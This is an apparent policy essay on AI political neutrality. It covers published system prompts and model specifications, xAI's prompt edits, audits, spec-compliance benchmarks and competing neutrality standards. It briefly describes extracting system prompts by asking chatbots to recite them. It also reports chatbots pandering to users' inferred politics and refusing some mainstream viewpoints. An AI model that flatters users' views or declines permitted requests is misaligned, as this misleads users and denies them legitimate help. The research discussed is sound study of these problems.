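| OpenAI | No | Users have extracted some prompts |
| Google DeepMind | No | |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No, for their own services | Others can run many of their models with a prompt of their choice |
| Alibaba | No | |

xAI may no longer publish its system prompts. Willison wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. xAI may have stopped by then, or he may have left it out. Either way, a voluntary policy can lapse without any announcement. When xAI promised to publish its prompts, DiResta warned that the promise might turn out to be "transparency theater" and that publication might end as soon as it embarrassed Musk.

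Anthropic's archive lets outsiders follow changes in policy. Neumann and colleagues used it to show that within months the company went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to prohibiting graphic sexual or violent content. In 2026, Willison had an AI coding tool turn the archive into a dated series of files, so anyone can see which words Anthropic added or removed between models.

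One of the published lines concerns a dispute in which Anthropic has a stake. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August, tells the model to confirm the suspension if asked, to treat the controls like any other political topic and to give a fair account without personal opinions. It also directs users to Anthropic's own statement for details. A critic could object that this referral favors Anthropic's side, but the instruction looks defensible because it also tells Claude to search for newer information where it can. Readers can debate this only because Anthropic published the line. If OpenAI or Google has written a similar instruction about a law that affects its business, the public has no official text to consult.

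Publishing its system prompt can put a company at a disadvantage. xAI drew weeks of criticism for lines in its public prompt, while critics of rivals with secret prompts had nothing to quote. That is a reason to require publication from every large developer instead of relying on voluntary disclosure. AI Futures Project suggests that governments consider such a mandate and adds that a mandate in any one large market could be enough, because a prompt published in one place is in effect published everywhere. In the United States, a mandate would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

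### Making publication reliable

After the July incident, Willison proposed that xAI's public repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The software that delivers a prompt to the chatbot would also send it to the public site, so no employee could deploy a prompt without publishing it. This would have exposed the lines that xAI restored by mistake in July, and also the May edit if that edit went through the same software. The developer would also have to publish every text that can fill a prompt's placeholders, except personal details such as a user's location.

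Each version also needs a date and time. Otherwise nobody can match a strange answer to the instructions in force when the model gave it. Edits can follow one another quickly. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the prompt of its X bot on 9 July 2025, added a milder version on 12 July and made further changes on 15 July. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories include the system prompt in a report on the model. But Neumann and colleagues point out that the Code requires no log of later changes, so the reported prompt can soon be out of date. They see the same weakness in the American rules on federal purchases of AI, which accept a disclosed prompt as evidence of neutrality.

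Somebody outside the company should then check that the published text matches the live prompt. The easiest way is to ask the chatbot to recite it. In July 2025 Willison tried several approaches on ChatGPT's study mode, a feature for students, and got the same text each time, so he concluded that it was probably genuine. But the method often fails. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a separate version of Grok 4, refused to show its prompt, Willison first thought this was deliberate secrecy. He then added that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that a text another user had extracted might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He could not determine which was true.

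An inspector with access to the developer's servers could check the published prompt much more reliably by taking a random sample of conversations, removing what the users wrote, and comparing the remaining instructions with the version published for the minute each conversation took place. This would catch outdated text, filled-in placeholders and secret additions. The inspector would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

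AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law to deal with developers who publish a false system prompt. Companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in a biscuit, but most don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish a false statement more harshly than silence. The group wants whistleblower protection and rewards for staff who report a secret second set of instructions, and expects that a company caught doing this would face at least a charge of securities fraud. The main advantage of publication over a vague promise of neutrality is that one employee with a screenshot can prove that a published prompt is false.

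Developers can also require a second person to approve each change before it goes live, but xAI's internal controls failed in three different ways. In February, reviewers reportedly missed the edit. In May, someone bypassed them, and in July an update restored instructions the company had meant to retire. Better software could fix all of these faults, for example by refusing any edit that lacks two signatures. Requiring approval protects a company against its own staff, but it does little to stop an owner who wants the change and employs the people who approve it. A public record of each edit, with the approver's role and a stated reason, would make an owner's order harder to hide.

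### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two main reasons for keeping prompts private, and the first is commercial. A prompt takes work to write, and some products consist of little else. OpenAI, for example, built study mode from custom instructions that it wrote with teachers and other education specialists, so a rival with the text could copy much of the feature. This argument is strongest for small companies that build on somebody else's model. It is weak for the largest chatbots, since Anthropic has published its prompts for more than two years and remains a leading developer. Competitors can often get the text anyway. By July 2025, nearly 66,000 users had starred one GitHub collection of prompts from AI tools.

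The other reason is security, since an attacker who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can more easily write a message that gets around it. Among the survey's respondents, 72.5% accepted this as a valid argument against publication, and 40% accepted the argument that people would use the prompts as political weapons, yet most still wanted openness. The studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed found that attackers extract secret prompts at consistently high rates, so secrecy hinders ordinary readers more than it hinders skilled attackers. Some material should still stay private, and AI Futures Project gives the example of a list of dangerous bomb-making techniques that a model must never mention. The group would let the developer black out such a passage, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the passage contains nothing else.

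Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *AISPA* to replace publication with confidential review. They examined 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. Developers would submit prompts to independent auditors before release, and prompts that met a common standard would receive a public certificate. This would protect trade secrets and cover many products that journalists will never look at.

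Confidential auditing is a poor substitute for publishing the system prompt where political steering is concerned. The public would have to trust the auditors' judgment of which instructions are fair, because it could not read the prompt itself. A certificate issued before release also would not cover a line that someone adds six months later. Confidential reviewers would be more useful for passages that a developer has good reason to redact. They could confirm, for example, that a redacted list of bomb-making techniques does not also contain an instruction about an election.

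## Publishing the model specification and training choices

Some groups want developers to publish the model specification, which guides post-training, as well as the system prompt, because a system prompt reveals nothing about training. The specification also affects more products, since a system prompt applies only to one product, such as the ChatGPT app, while trained behaviour carries over to every product that other companies build on the model.

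A published specification lets readers compare a model's answers with what the developer intended. If a chatbot declines to discuss a massacre, for example, people outside the company need the specification to tell whether the refusal is a fault in the model or a decision by the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons for publishing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about politics

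The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial subjects. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should describe laws, social norms and differing cultural views without taking a side, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where views differ, it should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely the view is accepted and how good the evidence for it is.

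OpenAI illustrates the rules with sample answers. In one, a user asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, and the model gives the arguments about revenue and fairness, then the risk to investment. In another, the model writes a critique of OpenAI for keeping its models closed because a user asks for one.

However, objectivity is only a default. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can instruct its chatbot to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the chatbot's users may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through system messages, its standing instructions to the model. But the Model Spec also instructs models to keep the text of those messages private by default, and OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so users cannot directly check the promise.

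Two other rules deal with outside pressure. Under the first, the model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This rule restrains campaigners but does little to stop OpenAI from steering opinion. Under the second, if local law forces OpenAI to remove something from an answer, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

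OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Both are partly about teenagers, and the notes mention no change to the political rules. The August update clarifies how a model should handle false premises. This matters in politics because a user who asks why a party rigged an election is assuming that it did.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explanation than on separate rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, whereas OpenAI wrote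 its specification mainly for people.

The companies also differ in what they disclose about amendments. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change, that staff from across the company approve the final text, and that many changes began with public feedback. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticises Anthropic for not explaining who is in charge of changes or who must approve them.

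Few other developers publish anything similar. In May 2025, the AI Futures Project knew of two companies that had more or less released their specifications, OpenAI and Anthropic. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* later gave the same two companies as examples and said that most companies publish nothing. Neither source lists a comparable document from Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

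### From written rule to answer

A published specification describes the behaviour a developer wants but leaves out most of how the developer produces it. Outsiders can read the specification and test the finished model, but they can see very little of the training in between.

| Step | What the developer does | What outsiders can see | How steering could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Drafts the specification and more detailed internal policies | The published part | An unpublished policy narrows the rule |
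| Samples and ratings | Turns rules into sample answers and tells raters what to prefer | Usually nothing | The instructions reward one side's framing |
| Trained model | Adjusts the model towards the preferred answers | Nothing directly | Extra training on chosen subjects |
| Observed answers | Adds a system prompt, search results and filters | The answers | An instruction outside the specification changes the result |

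OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention applies, for example, when a user asks whether governments should license the training of very large AI models. Somebody has to decide how much support each side has, and the sample answers and rating instructions contain that decision. If the instructions reward answers that treat supporters of licensing as a fringe, training will produce a slanted model even if the published rule stays the same.

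Most gaps between a specification's rules and a model's answers probably have innocent causes. OpenAI's specification describes how its models should behave up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach a model something by accident, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then give wrong answers when the situation changes.

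Anthropic has disclosed some of the intermediate steps in this process. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", the company described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* highlighted sample answers about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" and concluded that the company was adjusting Claude to political demands. Anthropic may instead have wanted to offset an existing lean to the left. Readers could debate its motives because they could see the sample answers, which are much more informative than the word "even-handedness".

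DiResta wants companies to disclose each manual adjustment to a model's behaviour that they make because of a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision, and to do so when they make it. This would expose the adjustments most likely to be steering, including those requested by a government.

### How closely models follow their specifications

Researchers have begun to measure how closely models follow their developers' specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. One AI model wrote test questions for each statement in a specification, the model under test answered them, and another model judged the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on an earlier version of the company's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models did comparatively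 well at presenting varied political opinions.

OpenAI also tests its own models against its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Part of the improvement is an artefact of grading older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking, which received the highest score, also graded its own answers.

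The test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to show how well a model follows any one political rule. Guo and Wolfe also used simple everyday requests and did not try to trick the model.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used a harsher test than OpenAI's and found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification, which are the rules worded as strict obligations. Two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of the hard constraints in Anthropic's specification. The test used four prompts for each rule, and the last put the model under adversarial pressure, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4o scored lower than in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

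The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5, made by one of the two companies whose specifications they were testing. When two other models judged the same answers, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score.

The same study could not establish that models follow their own developer's specification better than other models do, after adjusting for how hard each document is to follow. This may be because much of what the two companies ask for is ordinary good conduct that every developer trains for. If so, a model can comply with a published rule even if the rule had little influence on its behavior.

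Specifications are at least easier to test than laws. Of the rules Rhodes and Singer extracted from the two companies' documents, 68% were ones an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. The share was 32% for AI transparency laws, because those laws mostly impose duties on companies.

A model could score well on any of these tests even if its developer were using it to steer public opinion. The tests check whether individual answers break a rule, and thousands of answers can each comply but share a slant.

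### The case for compulsory publication

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from the first Trump administration, wants Congress to make the largest developers publish their model specifications. Each developer would have to state its training objectives, the values it intends the model to have, its policies for different kinds of content, and the changes it makes in post-training. Developers would also publish the results of tests for ideological neutrality. The institute thinks government should not dictate the ideological leanings companies give their models, but that Americans should know what those leanings are.

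The institute expects disclosure to work through markets and courts. Customers could leave a company that steers opinion, and plaintiffs could show that a company had fallen below the standards its competitors publish. Lawsuits suit people whom a model has harmed directly, such as Senator Marsha Blackburn, about whom a Google model invented criminal allegations in late 2025. But a voter who read a slanted summary of a tax bill would struggle to show an injury that a court could remedy, so disclosure would have to work against political steering mainly through the market.

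Most of the institute's evidence concerns models that lean left, and a specification would not reveal a lean that nobody intended. Its evidence of intent is an April 2025 exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies" than the new US tariffs, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The exchange may well have been a joke. If OpenAI had kept a public record of changes to its training, outsiders could have checked whether it acted on the suggestion.

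People with other political concerns have reached similar conclusions. DiResta, citing Grok and the whims of its owner, argues that a model will always reflect its owner's values and that the public should be able to see them. AI Futures Project worries about a future specification that requires a very powerful model to obey the chief executive even when this conflicts with its ethical rules. It found the specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic boring, which it considers the best possible outcome. People with these different concerns would probably disagree about which lines in a specification are objectionable, but they can all support publication without a government deciding that first.

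Existing laws require much less than this. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also list each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They don't have to explain how the model should treat political questions. The law also bans false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety plan.

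Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose a summary of their training datasets but not their instructions to raters. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a public specification. Signatories must tell the European Commission's AI Office which principles they intend a model to follow and which topics it should refuse, but they need not publish this description. The America First Policy Institute addresses its proposal to Congress but names no bill that would enact it.

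### Whether disclosure would change a company's behaviour

The market can discipline a developer only if someone reads the specification, users care about what it contains and can switch to another chatbot, and the company responds.

Reading a published specification is the easiest part of scrutinising it. Within a week of Anthropic publishing its constitution, the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative media watchdog, objected to passages about "large-scale disinformation campaigns" and scepticism towards unreliable websites. It complained that Anthropic had barely explained how Claude identifies either. The complaint is reasonable because a developer could decide during training which websites count as unreliable. The group also asked Claude whether AI policies should incorporate the First Amendment, but this is weaker evidence because a chatbot's answer to that question is a poor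 guide to its developer's rules.

It is much less certain that users will care enough to act. About two-thirds of the people in the survey on system prompts wanted openness, but they may not switch chatbots to get it. People also choose a chatbot because of its price, because it helps with their work, or because their employer pays for it. A slanted answer about licensing AI models does almost no harm to the individual user, because the harm falls on the public as a whole.

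The most serious weakness of publishing the specification is that users judge whether a rule is fair by their own political views, which the model may have helped to form. If a chatbot has convinced someone that regulating AI is futile, a specification that presents this as the expert consensus will look accurate to that person. Many people will also ask the chatbot to summarise the specification instead of reading it. Still, steering probably moves opinion on most subjects by only a small fraction of a point, and people who have never used the chatbot can also object to the specification.

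Dissatisfied users also need another model to switch to. Only two large developers publish specifications, so users can compare only those two, and this is a good reason to make publication compulsory. Competition should then work fairly well against a partisan slant, because a rival can win customers by offering a more balanced model, but it would not correct a slant that all the large developers share.

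Companies respond to embarrassment. In August 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's 200-page internal specification to Reuters. The document allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them, according to the America First Policy Institute. But deleting a passage does not retrain a model, and a company could also respond to criticism by making its rules vaguer. Somebody would therefore have to test the model again after the text changed.

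Disclosure probably works best against steering that favours one political party, because the other party has organisations that will read what the developer publishes and supporters who will object. It protects less against AI companies steering opinion about themselves.

### Developers that hide what they are doing

The hardest objection to this safeguard is that a company deliberately steering public opinion will leave the instruction to do so out of its public specification. A duty to publish can't fully answer this. As with system prompts, though, a false specification would expose the company to more legal risk than publishing nothing, and staff could report how it differed from the instructions they received.

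To steer a model through post-training, a company must tell its raters or AI graders what to prefer, and those instructions usually have to be written down. The Meta leak shows that a large company will write down rules it is unwilling to defend in public, and that such a document can get out. That document concerned child safety, but instructions about elections would probably take much the same form.

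However, the number of potential witnesses may be shrinking. If AI systems write the sample answers and rate them, a few loyal engineers could do work that once involved hundreds of contractors. When fewer people know about the instructions, it matters more that each of them feels safe reporting what they have seen.

The law protects such whistleblowers unevenly. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law, and political steering would normally be neither. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the government, so protection would depend on whether a false specification is illegal. AI Futures Project points to Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill on AI whistleblowers. The America First Policy Institute proposes going further and protecting anyone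 who tells federal or state authorities that a company has breached its transparency commitments. Under its proposal, whistleblowers could also receive part of any penalty, as they already can in securities cases.

Even with a witness, it may be hard to prove that a specification is false. OpenAI warns that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that the public version may leave out details. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. The test results suggest that these warnings are honest, but a company that was steering public opinion could use the same warnings to pass off a deliberately slanted answer as a training error. It would also be hard to show that a rating instruction contradicts a promise as broad as describing significant views fairly.

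A law could address this by requiring narrower statements. Each developer might have to list every political subject on which it had given raters or AI graders special instructions, and state whether it had a financial interest in that subject. A company with a secret instruction about the licensing of AI models would then have to disclose it or lie, and a leaked rating guide could prove that it had lied.

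## What a rule could mean by political neutrality

A neutrality rule forbids a model from favouring one political viewpoint over others, whereas a disclosure law allows any political lean that the developer is willing to disclose. The US government already requires neutrality of the models that federal agencies buy. To apply such a rule, an official needs a standard for telling neutral answers from slanted ones, and people in this debate use at least six.

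### Six standards

A model can stay neutral by declining to answer any question that calls for a political judgement, at most telling the user where else to look. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to take political quizzes.

An equal-space standard requires the model to give each side of a dispute the same space and prominence. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine held American broadcasters to a looser version, requiring them to air contrasting views on controversial issues. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* discusses both the doctrine as a precedent for AI and the risk of false equivalence, where a weak case looks as good as a strong one.

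Another standard compares two answers instead of judging one. A user who asks for criticism of socialism should get the same effort, tone and number of caveats as one who asks for criticism of capitalism. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) argues that bias lies in inconsistency rather than strong opinions, so a person who dislikes all animals equally is not biased against cats. In the paper's main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements.

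A model can also match public opinion, dividing its answers between positions in the same proportions as the population. Motoki et al. (2025) compared ChatGPT's values with those of the average American and found that they differed. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream views. Alternatively, a model can adopt the position that most of the relevant experts hold.

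Finally, the model can give users the viewpoint they ask for, so that a socialist and a libertarian can each get an analysis in their own terms. Models differ greatly in the range of viewpoints they will write from. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) told 27 models to write essays as people with extreme political views, then calculated how much of a two-dimensional political map each model would cover. DeepSeek-R1 covered about 1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 67%. Most of the models would not argue for authoritarian positions.

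Guessing a user's views is different from following a request. In *AI Pandering*, chatbots talked with simulated users who had political personas but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

Developers promise different kinds of neutrality. In *AI politically biased*, a newspaper test of chatbots reprinted by Jewish World Review, Google says it designed Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology, which resembles the equal-space standard. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally, which is closer to the mirrored-requests standard.

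### Two questions, six sets of answers

Suppose a user asks whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, and that 60% of the public and 85% of transport economists support the charge.

Another user asks whether crime rose last year. Police records and a large survey of victims both show it fell by 6%. The country has two parties of equal size. 80% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's believe crime rose, so 55% of the public is wrong.

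| Standard | Should the city charge drivers? | Did crime rise last year? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | No view | No answer, although the figures are public |
| Equal space | Half the answer for, half against | Half the answer for each belief |
| Same treatment of mirrored requests | Any verdict, if a user who asks about keeping entry free gets the same one | Any figure, true or false, if a user who asks whether crime fell gets the same one |
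| Match public opinion | 60% for, 40% against | 55% of answers wrongly report a rise |
| Follow expert consensus | Support, perhaps noting that 15% of economists disagree | It fell by 6% |
| Give the viewpoint asked for | Entirely for or entirely against | Whatever suits the user |

On the driving charge, no answer satisfies every standard. A model that devotes 85% of its answer to the case for the charge matches expert opinion. An auditor who expects equal space will find that answer slanted toward the charge by 35 points, and one who expects it to match public opinion will find it slanted by 25. If the developer then switches to equal space, an auditor who expects the answer to match expert opinion will report a slant of 35 points against the charge.

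Even a single standard can be ambiguous. If 60% of the public supports the charge, a model could match public opinion by giving 60% of every answer to the supporters' case, or by recommending the charge to six users in ten and advising the other four against it. The second method is balanced across the whole population but gives every user one-sided advice.

On crime, giving each side equal space and following public opinion would both require the model to mislead people, and following the experts is clearly best. This suggests using different standards for different questions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) recommends that models put factual accuracy first and stay neutral on most lawful questions about what people ought to value or do.

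That is sensible, but most political questions contain both kinds, as the rent-control example did. The 85% of economists who supported the driving charge were making both a forecast about traffic and a judgement about fairness, on which they have no special authority. A single standard is even harder to apply to the death penalty. In the newspaper test, two models argued against it, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Those answers are slanted by the standard of public opinion, and no fact about deterrence could settle whether the state should execute murderers.

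Training for accuracy may also produce a political lean. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, on collections of true and false statements. These reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher. The cause could be the facts themselves, the choice of statements in the collections, or something the models had learned earlier.

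### Letting both sides judge the answer

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), by Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposes letting the two sides of a dispute decide what is fair. Under its rule of "maximum equal approval", the developer surveys people on each side and asks whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Among the answers that all sides approve of equally, the developer picks the one with the highest approval. Suppose one draft about the driving charge wins approval from 90% of supporters and 45% of opponents, a second from 72% of each, and a third from 60% of each. Stray's rule selects the second.

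Stray rejects two simpler ideas of neutrality. One is that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind. A model trained this way would hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep users' opinions where they started. The other is that a model is neutral if its statements are true, but Stray points out that people can deceive each other using only facts.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of the definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Their dataset contains 208,152 ratings of AI answers by 7,434 people, or 28 each. Surveys on this scale show that developers can apply the idea.

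Equal approval works better for the driving charge than for the crime figures. People who believe that crime rose may reject any answer that plainly reports a fall, and a developer could then equalise approval only by being vague about the number. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a side. This is easy with two parties, but a dispute about water rights may have five sides, including a tiny one that is badly affected.

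### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), some of whom ran the experiment with the imaginary city budget, argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. They give several reasons. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain.

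Political neutrality is hard to achieve for technical reasons. People with political views choose the training text and rate the model's answers. Models also produce answers partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted reply.

These arguments defeat any rule that demands perfect neutrality in every sense, but they are weaker against a narrower rule. A regulator can require a model to put equal effort into mirrored requests without claiming that the political centre is neutral. Fisher and colleagues take a similar position. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

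| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does not answer | Users learn nothing, and refusing only one side's requests creates a slant |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Stating the current budget can look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody must define "reasonable", and answers get long |
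| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labelled answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer, whoever they are | The model cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own lean | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
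| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users must know how each model leans |

The first four approaches apply to a single answer, the next three to everything a model does, and the last to the whole market. For system transparency, the researchers suggest a "political nutrition label" showing a model's political leanings by subject and country.

The paper defines neutrality through diversity as variance across models' answers above some threshold. This definition is attractive because no official has to judge any answer. But variance measures only how spread out the answers are, so a market whose models ranged from the moderate left to the far left could pass. A market whose models all shared the industry's view of its own regulation could also pass if they differed enough on other questions.

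The researchers also checked which approximations of neutrality four models used in early 2025. They wanted models to present several viewpoints on questions of political opinion, and GPT-4o did so 99% of the time. They wanted a direct answer on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. They describe their choice of desired responses as subjective. Most readers would probably agree that a model need not present a case for torture, but a regulator who listed the statements that call for a direct answer would be making a political decision about which questions are open.

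### Separating viewpoint from accuracy

When a model's output correctly states that crime has fallen, it matches one party's position more than the other's, and a simple test of partisanship would count this as partisan. David Rozado, a computer scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, tried to correct this flaw with a framework published in *Theory and Society* in 2026. An earlier version appears in a Manifund funding proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*.

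The proposal scores a model on two scales. Viewpoint preference (VP) is the tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whatever the facts. Epistemic integrity (EI) is the quality of the model's reasoning. A model has high integrity if it tests claims impartially, recalls facts correctly, represents opposing arguments fairly and makes forecasts whose probabilities match what happens. Ideological bias (IB) combines the two:

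IB = VP × (1 − EI)

If two models both have a viewpoint preference of 0.6, a model with an epistemic integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, while one with an integrity of 0.2 has a bias of 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. Under this formula, a lean counts as bias only to the extent that the model reasons badly.

Rozado and Tetlock measure integrity with turnabout tests, which keep the evidence the same and reverse its political associations. A model might grade the same mathematical proof twice, once attributed to a left-wing author and once to a right-wing one. Rozado reports that when only the author's politics changed, the thirty models tested favoured the left slightly, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence itself had a political frame, as with studies of whether a policy worked, the leftward tilt was larger and did not shrink with capability. Telling the models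 to ignore political cues helped only partly.

The separation solves the problem of the crime figures. A model can agree with one party about a fact without being biased, as long as it would have agreed with the other party had the evidence pointed the other way. The separation also gives regulators something to test that does not depend on which party is right. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers write explicit norms for how their models form and express beliefs, alongside the existing norms for what models may say.

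Value questions remain a difficulty for the formula, because a model with perfect integrity has a bias of zero however strongly it favors one side. Such a model could get every fact about the death penalty right, describe both sides accurately and still advise every user to oppose it. Many people would call that bias, with good reason. A badly informed model with no viewpoint preference also scores zero.

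The formula could also hide narrow steering. Suppose a developer trains an otherwise excellent model to favour the developer's position on one liability bill. The viewpoint preference on that bill might be 1.0, but if auditors calculate integrity across thousands of unrelated tasks and get 0.95, the bias comes out at 0.05. They would need to measure both viewpoint preference and integrity on the subject where they suspect steering.

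The framework also leaves society or its regulators to decide how much neutrality to give up for accuracy when the two conflict. It only makes that political choice easier to see.

### Is there an unaltered model to return to?

If every model had a natural, truthful state that developers then corrupted, neutrality would mean leaving the model alone, and a regulator could avoid choosing among these standards. A US executive order of December 2025 refers to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". In response, the FTC (2026), the main US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

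ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the proposal, replies that no such natural state exists. A pretrained model reproduces common patterns in text whether or not they are true. Developers have to build in accuracy with the same methods they use to change a model's tone or politics. The firm also asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, so there is no single correct list that a developer could have departed from.

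Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree that post-training always involves value judgments. They add that a single statement in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that "accurate" has no clear meaning when applied to a model's behaviour as a whole or to a search engine's ranking.

There is still a case for using the pretrained model as a baseline. In Bladon and Bent's comparison of small open models, most were close to even-handed about international disputes until post-training. If that holds for larger models, post-training does add some political lean, and the pretrained model would be a useful reference point for measuring it. But it would be a poor model to return to, because it barely answers questions and somebody chose its training text too.

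Officials can also judge a particular change without having a perfectly neutral model. They can compare a chatbot's answers with and without one line of its system prompt, or before and after one round of post-training. If the model reported the fall in crime correctly before the developer intervened and denied it afterwards, the developer made the model less accurate. On the driving charge, the same comparison would show only that the answer had changed, and officials would still need a standard to decide whether the earlier answer was better.

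### What a regulator could check without taking sides

Every standard requires officials to read what a model wrote, which is partly why Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to government accuracy and neutrality standards. But some standards leave officials much more room than others to impose their own politics.

Defining neutrality by expert consensus leaves developers the most room to steer opinion, because the answer largely depends on which experts they choose. Defining it by public opinion is less objective than it looks, because pollsters get different results when they describe a driving charge as a tax than when they describe it as a clean-air measure. It also disadvantages minorities who hope to become majorities. If chatbots influence opinion, the polls that models are meant to match would partly reflect the models' own influence.

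Once officials have a list of political subjects, they can check almost mechanically whether a model refuses to discuss them, but choosing the subjects is itself a political decision. An official who listed climate change but not immigration would silence models only on climate change. Refusals also deprive voters of useful information. Giving each side equal space requires someone to decide which sides exist, which gives large parties an advantage.

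When a user asks for a particular viewpoint, an official needs to judge only whether the model did what the user wanted. This is a good standard for essays and speeches, where the user has chosen a side, but it offers little protection against steering, which affects users who asked an open question.

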